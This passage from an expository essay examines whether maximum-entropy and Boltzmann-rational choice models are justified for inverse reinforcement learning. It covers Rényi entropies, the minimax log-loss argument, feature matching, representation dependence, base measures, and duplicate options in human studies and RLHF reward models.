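for some positive number α, or maximises something that always ranks distributions in the same order. Rényi's entropies, a well-known generalisation of Shannon's, are the logarithms of these quantities. As α approaches 1 the rule becomes Shannon's, and α = 2 gives the sum of squares. The choice of α matters for the person who averages 1.5:

| α | Option worth 0 | Option worth 1 | Option worth 2 |
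|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | .128 | .243 | .628 |
| 1 | .116 | .268 | .616 |
| 2 | .083 | .333 | .583 |
| 10 | .013 | .475 | .513 |

Only α = 1 produces an exponential. As α grows, the answer approaches (0, .5, .5), which is how Simon's satisficer chooses. So if Uffink is right, a learner cannot determine from the conditions whether to expect Boltzmann-rational people or near-satisficers.

The dispute turns on system independence. Suppose that two drivers live in different cities, that each takes the motorway on 70 per cent of days, and that the learner knows nothing else about them. The 70 per cent figures leave the joint probabilities open, and different values of α fill them in differently:

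| α | Both take it | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .49 | .21 | .21 | .09 |
| 2 | .45 | .25 | .25 | .05 |

When α = 1, the joint probabilities are products of the separate ones. When α = 2 they aren't, so the learner lowers the probability that the first driver has avoided the motorway today from .30 to .17 on hearing that the second has.

Shore and Johnson's proof took for granted that the joint answer must be a product. Jizba and Korbel object that this goes beyond the condition as stated, since having no information about an interaction is different from knowing that there is none. They call the additional requirement strong system independence, and adding it leaves Shannon's entropy as the only candidate. *q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026) makes the same objection and treats the whole family as admissible for inference.

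The product rule looks right for drivers in different cities. A learner who moves from .30 to .17 has invented a connection between strangers, which a follower of Jaynes could fairly call unsupported information. One of the critics' best examples, from Jizba and Korbel, instead involves a joint measurement on a pair of quantum particles. For some values of the measured average, maximising Shannon's entropy predicts that the particles are entangled, a form of correlation with no classical counterpart, although an unentangled state fits the data equally well. Choosing α of 2 or more avoids the spurious entanglement. People can accept this example and still keep the product rule for commuters, but they are then relying on a judgement about commuters as well as on consistency.

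Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, set out to restore uniqueness without Shore and Johnson's hidden assumption. They require only that treating two systems separately or jointly gives the same result when we know the systems are independent. They prove that this leaves a one-parameter family. They then argue that the parameter can't depend on who is doing the inferring, because two people with the same information should agree, so it must belong to the system. Suppose one system is on Earth and another is in a distant galaxy. A joint treatment uses a single value of the parameter, and it can match both separate treatments only if the two systems have the same value. Any other system on Earth is also independent of the distant one, so it must have that value too, and the parameter is therefore the same for all systems.

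Caticha and Giffin use experience to identify the universal value, because consistency doesn't determine it. Statistical mechanics amounts to inference with Shannon's entropy, and they know of no exception to its success for systems at or near thermal equilibrium. They conclude that the universal value is the one that gives Shannon's entropy.

This argument is ingenious, but it would make the exponential form of the Pittsburgh taxi drivers' choice model rest on the success of thermodynamics and the premise that one rule of inference serves for every system. Caticha and Giffin make that premise explicit when they argue that if a rule of general applicability exists, its parameter must be a universal constant. Their opponents don't accept that there is such a rule. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025), a guide for practitioners, advises giving up Shannon's form where strong system independence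 fails, and gives examples from economics and ecology. Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, likewise concludes that the structure and physical properties of a system should guide the choice of entropy. Somazzi and Garlaschelli (2025) propose a further axiom for choosing among families of entropies, which favours Rényi's, but that family still has a free parameter that must be set from data.

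Paris (1998) also reports, in *Common sense and maximum entropy*, that maximising entropy is the only inference process that obeys certain principles of common sense, and argues that a single principle is enough within what he calls a "rather narrow context". Strong enough principles therefore imply that one should maximise Shannon's entropy. The disagreement is about how strong they can be before they become assumptions about the world rather than requirements of consistency. A learner who accepts them has a reason to use the exponential form when forecasting from averages.

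### A forecaster against Nature

The most concrete argument is based on a forecasting task rather than on which measure is right. A forecaster announces probabilities for what a person will choose, then receives a penalty called log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual choice. Her loss is 0 if she gave that choice a probability of 1, 0.69 if she gave it 0.5, and 4.61 if she gave it 0.01.

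The forecaster knows only that the person's choices among options worth 0, 1 and 2 have an average value of 1.5. After she announces her probabilities, an imaginary opponent, whom game theorists call Nature, looks at the distributions that average 1.5 and picks the one that makes her expected loss as large as possible. She wants to announce the probabilities that make this worst-case expected loss as small as possible.

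In *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (2004), Grünwald and Dawid prove that she should announce the distribution with the highest entropy. They trace the result to the mathematician Flemming Topsøe, who published it in 1979, and say that it had attracted little attention since. Gleave and Toyer appeal to the same result when they introduce maximum entropy to students of IRL.

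The proof has two steps. If the forecaster announces the Boltzmann probabilities (.116, .268, .616), her penalties when the person picks the options worth 0, 1 and 2 are 2.152, 1.318 and 0.484. Each penalty is 0.834 lower than the one before, because taking the logarithm of an exponential gives a straight line. Her expected loss therefore depends only on the person's average reward:

expected log loss = 2.152 − 0.834 × average reward

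Her expected loss is 0.901 for anybody who averages 1.5. For a satisficer who splits their choices evenly between the two better options, it is half of 1.318 plus half of 0.484, which is 0.901. For someone who chooses according to (.25, 0, .75), it is a quarter of 2.152 plus three quarters of 0.484, which is also 0.901. Nature's choice among such people therefore doesn't affect her expected loss, and Grünwald and Dawid call a forecast with this property an equaliser rule.

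Equalising isn't enough on its own, because a uniform forecast also equalises, at a cost of 1.099. The second step shows that no forecast can guarantee less than 0.901. Under log loss, nobody does better on average than by announcing the truth, and the expected loss of any other forecast equals the entropy of the truth plus the relative entropy of the truth from the forecast. Nature is free to make the Boltzmann distribution the truth. Its entropy is 0.901, so every other forecast then costs more than that. The table compares five forecasts:

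| Forecast | Loss if the truth is (0, .5, .5) | Loss if it is (.116, .268, .616) | Loss if it is (.25, 0, .75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (.05, .40, .55) | 0.757 | 0.962 | 1.197 |
| (.116, .268, .616) | 0.901 | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| (.20, .10, .70) | 1.330 | 1.023 | 0.670 |
| (.333, .333, .333) | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| (0, .5, .5) | 0.693 | infinite | infinite |

Three of the rivals beat the Boltzmann forecast for some kinds of person, but each does worse for other kinds. The forecaster's distribution doesn't have to meet the constraint of averaging 1.5, and the uniform one doesn't. Grünwald and Dawid point out that her best forecast meets it anyway.

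The game also explains why Shannon's entropy is the quantity to maximise. The entropy of a distribution is the expected log loss of a forecaster who knows that distribution to be the truth. Nature therefore maximises entropy when it chooses the person who would be hardest to predict even for such a forecaster, and so Nature and the forecaster arrive at the same distribution. Unlike the talk of least commitment, this justifies the measure by its role in prediction.

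Log loss is clearly the right penalty for some purposes, and Grünwald and Dawid mention two. One is data compression, where a good code uses about −log₂ p bits for an outcome to which it gives probability p, so log loss is the length of the message. The other is Kelly gambling, where a bettor divides her money among the possible outcomes in every round. If each of the three options pays three times the stake, a bettor who divides her money in the Boltzmann proportions will increase it by about 22 per cent a round in the long run, whichever distribution averaging 1.5 is the true one.

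Log loss is also a natural score for choice models, and Ziebart and colleagues used it on the taxi data. Their model's average log loss on withheld routes was 6.85, compared with 7.91 for a rival model that applied an exponential rule to each turn separately. Their model therefore typically gave the drivers' actual routes nearly three times as much probability. This is evidence that it forecasts these drivers better than the rival does, but it doesn't test the exponential form, because both models share it.

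### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds only if the constraint is true. If the forecaster believes that the person averages 1.5 when the real figure is 1.2, her expected loss is 1.151. She would have done better with the uniform forecast if the real average were anywhere below about 1.26. If the person instead averages more than 1.5, her expected loss is less than 0.901, so an error in that direction is harmless. A forecaster who is unsure how well people choose therefore has some reason to guess low, which means using a smaller β.

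The guarantee also depends on the penalty. Grünwald and Dawid's main result is that each loss function has its own entropy and that, under fairly general conditions, maximising it is the major step towards the best worst-case decision. The Brier score, for example, penalises the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Its entropy is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, so the best worst-case forecast is (.083, .333, .583), whose probabilities rise in equal steps. If the forecaster instead has to name only one option, and loses a point if she is wrong, the matching entropy is highest at (0, .5, .5), so the satisficer replaces the Boltzmann-rational person as the hardest to predict.

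So the exponential rule is the cautious choice for forecasters who are scored by log loss, and others may need a different rule. When a car is deciding whether to pull out in front of another driver, what matters is the harm from mispredicting particular manoeuvres, and the theorem for log loss gives no guarantee against that harm.

Even with the right penalty, there is a case against planning for the worst. Grünwald and Dawid stay neutral on whether anyone should maximise entropy, and they warn that minimax reasoning, which makes the worst case as mild as possible, has problems of its own. The table shows one. The forecast (.05, .40, .55) does much better than the Boltzmann forecast for satisficers, but it does badly for people who will take the worst option and never the middle one. Most of us would guess that satisficers are more common, and a forecaster who shares that guess has a good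 reason to depart from the Boltzmann probabilities. Minimax reasoning doesn't let her use the guess unless she can turn it into a constraint.

For reward inference, the most serious limit is that the guarantee covers only forecasts of behaviour. Log loss does affect which reward function is inferred. Bayes's rule multiplies the probabilities that a hypothesis gave to each observed choice, so the log odds between two hypotheses shift by exactly the difference in their total log loss. But because this depends on the rivals' losses too, a ceiling on the true reward function's loss does not by itself ensure that it becomes the most probable hypothesis.

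The theorem limits how high the log loss can be under the true reward function, but the loss under a false one can be lower still, which can lead the learner to favour the false one strongly. Suppose a satisficer chooses 100 times and takes the options worth 1 and 2 fifty times each. The learner starts with equal probability on two hypotheses: that the options are worth 0, 1 and 2, which is true, and that they are worth 0, 2 and 2, which is false. It sets β to 0.834 for both. The log loss per choice is 0.901 under the true hypothesis, as the theorem guarantees, and 0.783 under the false one. Over 100 choices the difference adds up to 11.8, which by Bayes's rule gives odds of about 130,000 to 1 in favour of the false hypothesis.

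### Matching averages

Ziebart and colleagues invoke a different guarantee for their method, one that does concern reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of the counts, a robot that matches the drivers' averages earns as much reward as they do. This guarantee comes from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). They wanted a robot to perform as well as an expert without anyone having to write down what the expert was trying to achieve.

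In place of road counts they use features such as being in the middle lane or having just hit another car. The weights are unknown, except that their sizes add up to at most 1. Write w for the true weights, μ_E for the expert's expected feature totals over a whole trajectory, and μ for the robot's. Rewards that come later count for less in these totals. The difference between the robot's expected reward and the expert's is then

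|w·μ − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ − μ_E‖ ≤ ‖μ − μ_E‖,

where the bars around vectors stand for ordinary length. If the robot's totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, it earns within ε of what the expert earns, so an approximate match is good enough.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm for bringing the totals close works in rounds. It starts with an arbitrary behaviour and finds the weights under which the expert beats every behaviour found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best behaviour for those weights, adds it to the list, and repeats until the margin has shrunk to ε. The robot can then pick one of the listed behaviours at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average totals as close as possible to the expert's. The weights change each round and are used only to guide the search. They state that the algorithm does not necessarily recover the expert's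 reward function, and that the guarantee depends only on matching the features.

The expert's true totals are unknown as well, so the robot has to estimate them from demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove that m demonstrations are enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × log(2k/δ),

where k is the number of features and γ is the factor by which each step's reward counts for less than the step before. Take 22 features, a γ of 0.9, a tolerated error of 1 per cent of the largest possible total reward, and 95 per cent confidence. The formula asks for about three million demonstrations. It is a worst-case bound, and far fewer might do in practice, but the guarantee as proved is expensive.

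This guarantee gives no reason to maximise entropy, because it depends only on matching the feature averages. In the three-option example, if the numbers 0, 1 and 2 are the only feature, a robot that follows any distribution averaging 1.5 earns an expected 1.5 times the true weight, just as the person does. Abbeel and Ng's own algorithm never computes an entropy, and Ziebart and colleagues inherit the guarantee because their model matches averages. Maximising entropy gives them better protection as forecasters, but it doesn't change the reward their robot can expect, provided the reward is a weighted sum of the features.

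If the reward is not a weighted sum of the features, the choice among matching models matters. Suppose a commuter has three routes, with 0, 1 and 2 miles of motorway. She dislikes changing from one kind of road to another, so the mixed route is worth 0 to her and the other two are worth 1 each. She takes the route without motorway a quarter of the time and the all-motorway route three quarters of the time, which averages 1.5 miles of motorway. A robot that uses the maximum entropy distribution matches that average, but it takes the mixed route 27 per cent of the time, so its average reward is 0.73 where hers is 1. Abbeel and Ng prove that such shortfalls are at most proportional to the largest amount by which the true reward departs from a weighted sum, so they are small when the features are nearly right. In this example the robot also learns a positive weight on motorway miles, so it wrongly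 ranks the mixed route above the route without motorway.

The guarantee also holds only where the robot matched the averages. Suppose that in the drivers' home city, each extra mile of motorway on a route means exactly two fewer traffic lights. A learner could then explain the drivers' choices by a liking for motorways, a dislike of traffic lights, or any mixture of the two, and each explanation would reproduce the drivers' averages equally well. But these explanations would lead to different routes in a second city that has quiet back streets without lights. The robot has no demonstrations to match there, so it must rely on the weights it learned, and neither the forecasting game nor matching the averages guarantees that these are the drivers' own.

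## Does the answer depend on how the options are divided up?

All the justifications in the previous section start by giving equal weight to every option on a list, but the same situation usually allows several lists. In *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed that the maximum entropy distribution can change with the list even when the constraint stays the same. His example fixes a die's average at 55/14, about 3.93 spots, and compares the usual six outcomes with a finer list of fourteen.

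A coloured lamp gives one refinement of this kind. Suppose the lamp lights up after each toss. It is always white after a one, white or red after a two or a four, and white, red or green after a three, a five or a six. Someone who notes the colour as well as the spots distinguishes 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 14 outcomes, and has no information about how often each colour appears. If all fourteen are equally probable, the average is exactly 55/14, so the constraint gives no reason to depart from uniform. Adding up the colours gives the probability of each face:

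| Spots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six outcomes | .111 | .129 | .150 | .174 | .202 | .234 |
| Fourteen outcomes | .071 | .143 | .214 | .143 | .214 | .214 |

Both rows have a mean of 55/14. With six outcomes, each face is 1.16 times as probable as the face with one fewer spot. With fourteen outcomes, a three is more probable than a four only because the lamp has more colours for threes. Each distribution has the higher entropy on the list of outcomes used to derive it. Over the six faces, the entropies are 1.76 for the top row and 1.73 for the bottom row. Over the fourteen outcomes, they are 2.61 and 2.64 if we split each face's probability evenly among its colours. So "least committal" has no definite meaning until we specify which outcomes to count.

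### Representation dependence

This problem is called representation dependence. Jaeger (2013), in *Measure Selection*, illustrates it with life on Mars. Someone who knows only that the probability of life there is at most 0.9 should put it at 0.5, according to the principle of maximum entropy. But if she describes the planet with two statements, that it has plant life and that it has animal life, there are four combinations of true and false, and three of them include life. The principle then gives 0.75, even though she has learned nothing new about Mars.

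Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, give an example in which the choice of words changes the answer to a question that the information doesn't address. Suppose we are told that half of all birds fly. If we describe things by whether they are birds and whether they fly, there are four kinds of thing, and maximising entropy makes the probability that something is a bird 1/2. We can express the same fact using whether they are birds and whether they are flying birds instead. There are then only three kinds, because every flying bird is a bird, and the probability that something is a bird rises to 2/3.

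Halpern and Koller prove that any rule whose answers don't depend on how the options are divided up must be very weak. If what we know consists of plain facts, without probabilities, such a rule supports essentially no conclusions beyond what follows by logic. It doesn't even let us presume that two statements are independent when we have no information about either.

Jaeger constructs a rule that avoids this dependence. The rule groups together all outcomes that the constraints treat alike, maximises entropy over the groups, and leaves the probabilities within each group open. It gives 0.5 for life on Mars in both vocabularies. For the die with the lamp, it gives the probabilities in the six-outcome row and leaves those of the colours open. But its answers are often ranges, and a small change in the constraints can change them abruptly. For example, if we know only that an event has a probability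 of at most 0.999, the rule gives it 0.5, but if we raise that limit to 1, which leaves us with no information, the rule allows anything from 0 to 1.

Reward inference could hardly use such a rule, because a constraint on the average reward treats all options with the same reward alike. Two equally good routes on opposite sides of a city would fall into one group, and the rule would not give either route the definite probability that Bayes's rule needs. The groups would also change with the hypothesis about the driver's reward.

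Another response is to accept that the vocabulary should matter. Halpern and Koller conclude that the choice of language is informative, and that we shouldn't expect a rule to be completely independent of it. They propose rules whose answers stay the same under only certain changes, such as replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green", but not replacing "red" with "sparrow". This is sensible when the vocabulary belongs to the person whose opinion we are describing. In reward inference, though, the list of options usually comes from a map or a simulator, and its level of detail reflects what the mapmaker or programmer needed. We can learn something about the driver from this list only if she divides up her options in the same way.

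### Choosing a base measure

The standard reply to the objection is to state the starting weights openly. Instead of maximising Shannon's entropy, the learner minimises the relative entropy from a chosen base measure q. The Lagrange multiplier calculation goes through as before and gives

P(c) = q(c) exp(β r(c)) / Σ q(c′) exp(β r(c′)).

When q is uniform, this is the Boltzmann rule. For the die with the lamp, we can give each face a starting weight of 1/6 and divide that weight evenly among the face's colours. The fourteen-outcome calculation then gives the same probabilities for the faces as the six-outcome one.

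Grünwald (2013), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, states the general result. Two lists give the same answer to any question that both can express, provided that their base measures agree and both can express the constraint. He explains this with Kelly gambling, in which the base measure fixes the odds. Suppose a bookmaker sells six tickets, one for each face, each costing 1 and paying 6. If the bookmaker replaces them with fourteen tickets, each costing 1 and paying 14, the odds change. A bet on a one now pays 14 per unit staked, but covering all three colours of a three costs 3 units and pays 14, or 4.67 per unit, so the two games have different best strategies. If the bookmaker instead pays 18 on each colour of a three, and adjusts the other tickets in the same way, every face again pays 6 per unit and the gambler can bet as before.

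Stating a base measure removes the inconsistency, but somebody still has to choose the measure. Grünwald finds this choice unproblematic when physical knowledge singles out a natural list of options, as the symmetry of a die singles out its six faces, or when there is already a prior distribution to update. Otherwise, uniform weights on one list are no better supported than uniform weights on another.

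Some IRL methods require the designer to choose a base measure. In relative entropy IRL, it comes from a baseline policy, a rule for how someone would act before the learner takes reward into account. Snoswell and colleagues show that this method and Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 method are the same model with different base measures. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a reference policy, and suggests a simple one whose gradient is easy to compute, such as a uniform distribution or a bell curve.

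In their equations, the inferred value of an action depends on the logarithm of the ratio of its observed probability to its reference probability. Suppose a demonstrator takes each of two actions half the time. If the reference policy also gives each action a probability of one half, the inferred values are equal. If the reference policy gives them 20 and 80 per cent, the same behaviour implies that the first action is more valuable by log 4, or 1.39, when the temperature parameter (1/β in the Boltzmann formula) is 1.

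### When the base measure does no harm

Grünwald works out which questions depend on the choice of base measure. The choice doesn't affect the average of any quantity that equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the constrained quantities, because every distribution that meets the constraints gives that quantity the same average. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for matching averages concerns such a quantity, so it holds for any base measure.

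The forecaster's expected log loss has the same property, as long as we measure it relative to her base measure. She can therefore know how well she will do on average even if her probabilities are wrong.

Other questions depend on the constrained quantity in a more complicated way. For example, the number of spots on a die determines whether a toss is even, but knowing the average number of spots doesn't tell us how often tosses are even. For these questions, Grünwald suggests putting uniform weights on the possible values of the constrained quantity, here the numbers one to six, rather than on the outcomes. The answer is then the same however finely we divide the outcomes. Where the constrained quantity doesn't settle the question at all, as with the colour of the lamp, he considers any specific guess basically arbitrary and advises against using maximum entropy.

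This is useful advice for forecasting, but the goal of reward inference is to estimate the multipliers, which depend on the base measure even where the forecasts don't. Consider a driver with one route of 20 minutes and nine of 22 minutes, who takes the 20-minute route on half her trips. Her average trip is 21 minutes. With uniform weights on routes, a driver who didn't care about time would take the quick route one time in ten, so taking it half the time indicates a strong dislike of delay, with a weight of −1.10 per minute. Grünwald's proposal puts equal weights on the two durations instead. A driver who didn't care about time would then have a quick trip half the time, which is what we observe, so the weight is zero. Both models predict her share of quick trips perfectly, but the first implies that she dislikes delay and the second implies that she is indifferent to it.

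### Counting routes and counting turns

Ziebart and colleagues used an example of this disagreement in their 2008 paper to argue for their own method. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. Two roads leave A: one splits at a junction into routes 1 and 2, and the other is route 3, which goes directly to B. Maximising entropy over whole routes gives each route a probability of one third.

Earlier IRL methods applied the exponential rule at each turn, valuing a turn by the best route still available after it. At A, both roads lead to equally good routes, so each gets a probability of one half. At the junction, one of these halves is split equally between routes 1 and 2, so they get 25 per cent each and route 3 gets 50 per cent. The same figures follow from a base measure that describes a driver who chooses uniformly at random at every fork. The probabilities of one third also come from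 a base measure, one that weights all routes equally.

If we run the calculation backwards, from observed behaviour to reward, the two ways of counting lead to different conclusions:

| Shares of routes 1, 2 and 3 | Route 3 when counting routes | Route 3 when counting turns |
|---|---|---|
| 33, 33 and 33 per cent | as good as the others | worse by 0.69 |
| 25, 25 and 50 per cent | better by 0.69 | as good as the others |

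A driver who takes each of the three routes a third of the time heads for the junction on two trips in three, twice as often as she takes the direct road, route 3. A learner that counts turns infers that the road to the junction is better than the direct road by log 2, or 0.69. Since she takes the two routes beyond the junction equally often, it infers that each is better than route 3 by that amount. If β is 0.5 per minute, as in one row of the opening three-route example, this equals a delay of 1.4 minutes on route 3. A learner that counts routes finds no difference between the three routes.

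Maximum causal entropy also gives a rule for each turn, but here it gives the same answer as counting routes, because its soft maximum makes the junction worth 0.69 more than either route beyond it. The road to the junction therefore draws two thirds of the trips. The two models differ on whether a second equally good route ahead makes a road more attractive, which is partly a question about drivers.

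Ziebart and colleagues object that, when we count turns, equally good routes can have different probabilities and the best route may not be the most probable. In their example, the probabilities also differ on the return trip from B to A. The model that counts routes predicted the withheld taxi trips better, which supports using it for Pittsburgh cab drivers. Cab drivers know the city and can compare whole routes, but the model that counts turns might better fit a visitor who follows signs.

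Counting routes has its own weakness, because the prediction depends on what the map treats as a separate route. If the city opens a service lane beside the last block of route 3, the direct road, and someone adds it to the map, there are now four routes, and the predicted share of trips on the direct road rises from one third to one half. Yet drivers have gained no reason to go that way except the choice of lane at the end. If a driver still takes the direct road on a third of her trips, the learner will infer that she has come to dislike it.

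The taxi model contains other decisions of this kind. To save computation and limit routes that go round in circles, Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to a fixed class of "reasonably good paths", so every other path had a starting weight of zero. They also estimated a penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which makes routes with many short roads less likely. If a mapmaker cut one road into ten segments instead of five, the road would count as seven seconds slower in the fitted model.

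The same fault affects ordinary reinforcement learning when designers reward an agent for varying its actions. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) points out that varied actions need not have varied results. If four of an agent's five buttons move it right, pressing all five equally often moves it right 80 per cent of the time. The paper proposes measuring the entropy of the states the agent reaches next rather than that of its actions.

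### Similar paths in a human study

Economists call the effect of the service lane the duplicates problem. They raised it long ago as an objection to Luce's axiom of choice, from which the Boltzmann rule can also be derived. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people's choices show the effect. The researchers recruited 80 people online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded three who failed an attention check. Each participant saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and chose a path from start to goal.

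In the control version, one good path passed to the left of the obstacle and its mirror image passed to the right, and 47.5 per cent of participants went left. The other version added two paths on the right, with the same length and number of turns as the original right-hand path. The Boltzmann rule keeps the odds between any two paths fixed, so each of the three right-hand paths should stay slightly more popular than the left-hand one, and the share going left should fall to 23 per cent. Bobu and colleagues' own model treats the three similar paths as one option and predicts that the share stays at 47.5 per cent. The observed share was 41 per cent.

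The researchers' statistical test rejects the Boltzmann prediction at the 5 per cent level and does not reject their own. But the groups were small (the figures correspond to 19 of 40 people in the control group and 15 of 37 in the other), and the test treats the control share as exact. If we allow for chance variation in both groups, the result is about 1.8 standard errors from the Boltzmann prediction, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The study is therefore suggestive but not strong evidence that people group similar paths. Neither model fitted fully, since participants also favoured one of the three right-hand paths over the other two.

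Now consider a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality and sees only the second group. If the 59 per cent who went right had divided evenly, each right-hand path would have a share of 19.7 per cent. The learner infers that the left-hand path is better than each of them by

log(.41 / .197) = 0.73.

The control group's choices imply a gap of log(.475 / .525), or −0.10, which is a slight preference for the right. So the learner has inferred a clear preference for the left from people who apparently had none. With β at 0.5 per minute, the false preference would equal about a minute and a half.

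The error can grow without limit as similar paths are added to the list. If the list contained a hundred similar paths on the right and 41 per cent of people still went left, the inferred gap would be 4.2. Robots routinely face lists like this because the possible movements of an arm form a continuum, so any movement has countless others that differ from it by a millimetre. Bobu and colleagues add that a movement through a narrow gap between two obstacles has fewer similar alternatives than one through open space.

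This unevenness changes how much a learner infers from each demonstration. A demonstration in a crowded region has many similar alternatives that are also good, so its probability is low under the true reward and it provides weak evidence. A demonstration in a sparse region has few such alternatives and counts for more than it should. In one of the researchers' simulations, the Boltzmann learner gave almost no weight to two demonstrations from a crowded region and became confident based on the others. It happened to be right, but it would have been just as confident in the wrong objective if the crowding had been reversed.

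### Correcting for similarity

Bobu and colleagues correct for crowding by dividing each trajectory's exponentiated reward by its total similarity to all the trajectories, itself included:

P(ζ) ∝ exp(r(ζ)) / Σ s(ζ, ζ′)

Here s is large when two trajectories have similar features. If three trajectories are nearly identical, each has a total similarity of 3, and together they count as much as one trajectory that resembles no others. This amounts to a base measure that gives less weight to trajectories in crowded regions.

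The correction requires a measure of similarity, and many are possible. Bobu and colleagues use a bell-shaped function of the distance between two trajectories' features. Its width, called the bandwidth, determines how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. For the study itself they simply assumed that the three right-hand paths were full duplicates, which is why the model predicts exactly 47.5 per cent. If the three paths were instead a distance d apart, and the left-hand path too far away to count as similar, the prediction would depend on the bandwidth:

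| Bandwidth | Predicted share going left |
|---|---|
| d/4 | 23 per cent |
| d/2 | 28 per cent |
| d | 40 per cent |
| 2d | 45 per cent |

A bandwidth close to d would have matched the observed 41 per cent almost exactly. A narrow one would have reproduced the Boltzmann rule, and so would a very wide one, because the left-hand path would then also count as similar to the others, and all four paths would have the same number of similar alternatives.

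In their later experiments, the researchers set the bandwidth automatically, choosing the value that best describes how a sample of trajectories is spread out. This keeps them from picking a convenient value, but it uses no information about which trajectories people regard as alike.

The choice of features matters just as much. Participants apparently grouped the paths by which side of the obstacle they passed, although the instructions were only about path length and avoiding the obstacle. If path length were the learner's only feature, all four good paths would have the same feature value, and the correction would have no effect. Bobu and colleagues simulated a milder case, in which the learner lacked two features that affected similarity but not reward. Their model still inferred the reward better than the Boltzmann model did. They advise caution about this result, because if a hidden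 feature separated all the options, people who follow their model would behave almost exactly as the Boltzmann rule predicts.

Whether the correction improves inference depends on how people choose. The researchers simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model and used both models to infer rewards from every set. Each model did better on the demonstrations it had generated. If people don't group similar options, the correction introduces errors.

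They then tried both models on a robot arm. Twelve people guided its movements while it carried a coffee mug, in one task keeping the mug away from a laptop. The arm has too many possible movements to list, so the learner compares each demonstration with a random sample, which serves as its list of options. In the laptop task, drawing a new sample of 10, 30 or 100 movements changed the Boltzmann learner's conclusions from a single demonstration much more than it changed the corrected learner's. With samples of 300 or 1,000, the two learners did not differ significantly. But when the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, the Boltzmann learner was more consistent at the smallest sample size. The experiment measured consistency, not accuracy, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

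### Near-duplicate answers in preference data

The duplicates problem can also affect the reward models used in RLHF. Annotators see both of the answers they compare, but the reward model learns from many comparisons together, and the collection of answers can contain near-duplicates. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that when the Bradley–Terry model is fitted in the standard way, adding an answer almost identical to an existing one can substantially change the rewards of the others.

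If all annotators shared one reward function and followed the Bradley–Terry model, enough comparisons would recover that function whether or not the data contained duplicates. But when annotators disagree, the fitted rewards rank answers by their average win rate against the other answers in the collection, so the ranking depends on which other answers are included.

Take three descriptions of Paris, about romance, art and food. Of the annotators, 35 per cent rank them romance, art, food; 25 per cent rank them romance, food, art; and 40 per cent rank them art, food, romance. They nearly always choose according to their rankings. Romance beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, and art beats food 75 per cent of the time. These are the average win rates before and after someone adds a second, nearly identical description about food:

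| Description | One about food | Two about food |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 60.0 per cent | 60.0 per cent |
| Art | 57.5 per cent | 63.3 per cent |
| Food | 32.5 per cent | 38.3 per cent |

Art now has the highest reward because it does well against food and there are more food options to compare it with. No annotator's opinion has changed, and romance still beats art in a direct comparison.

Procaccia and colleagues produced a similar reversal using the language model GPT-4o mini. It wrote descriptions of Paris and also played three groups of annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art did after the researchers added near-duplicates. They present this as an illustration and say it doesn't show how often duplicates cause problems in practice.

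Their remedy resembles that of Bobu and colleagues. It weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In their illustration, the possible answers fill a square, and the data contain the answers at three of its corners. The top-right answer has a weight of .375. Adding a near-copy just to its left gives the pair a combined weight of .42, and each of the other two answers loses less than .04. They prove that rewards fitted with these weights are robust to near-duplicates if annotators' rewards change smoothly between similar answers. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this robustness requirement as treating near-duplicates as redundant representations of the same region.

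The designer still has to choose a space of possible answers and a way to measure distance in it. Procaccia and colleagues measure distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers a language model uses to represent texts, and in their main experiment they use a cube as the space. They report similar results for other spaces and note that other weighting schemes could serve the same purpose.

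*Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) shows how sensitive such decisions can be. It concerns models that choose among written options, and counts two options as clones if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.50. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings and is 1 when they match. The researchers measured it on questions to which they had added five paraphrases, after processing the embeddings in three ways:

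| Processing of the embeddings | Paraphrases of one option | Different options |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.796 |
| Subtract the average for the question | 0.193 | −0.287 |
| Subtract the average for all texts | 0.931 | 0.463 |

If the researchers leave the embeddings unchanged, typical pairs of different options count as clones. If they subtract each question's own average, typical paraphrases no longer count as clones. Only subtracting the average for all texts classifies typical pairs of both kinds correctly, and different options are then just 0.037 from the threshold. Even with that version, adding five paraphrases reduced accuracy from 88 to 57 per cent when the correction acted only on the model's final readout.

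## Who chooses the constraints, and do they describe people?

A designer who has settled on a list of options and a base measure still has to decide which averages to fix, and at what values. The values come from data, and can mislead when there is little of it. Suppose someone tosses a die once and gets a six. The only distribution over the faces with an average of 6 gives a six every time, so a learner who used the observed average as a constraint would be certain, after one toss, that the die always lands on six.

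Jaynes avoids this absurdity by supposing that someone has tossed the die in his example a very large number of times, but in reward inference there are often only a handful of demonstrations.

### From a sample to a constraint

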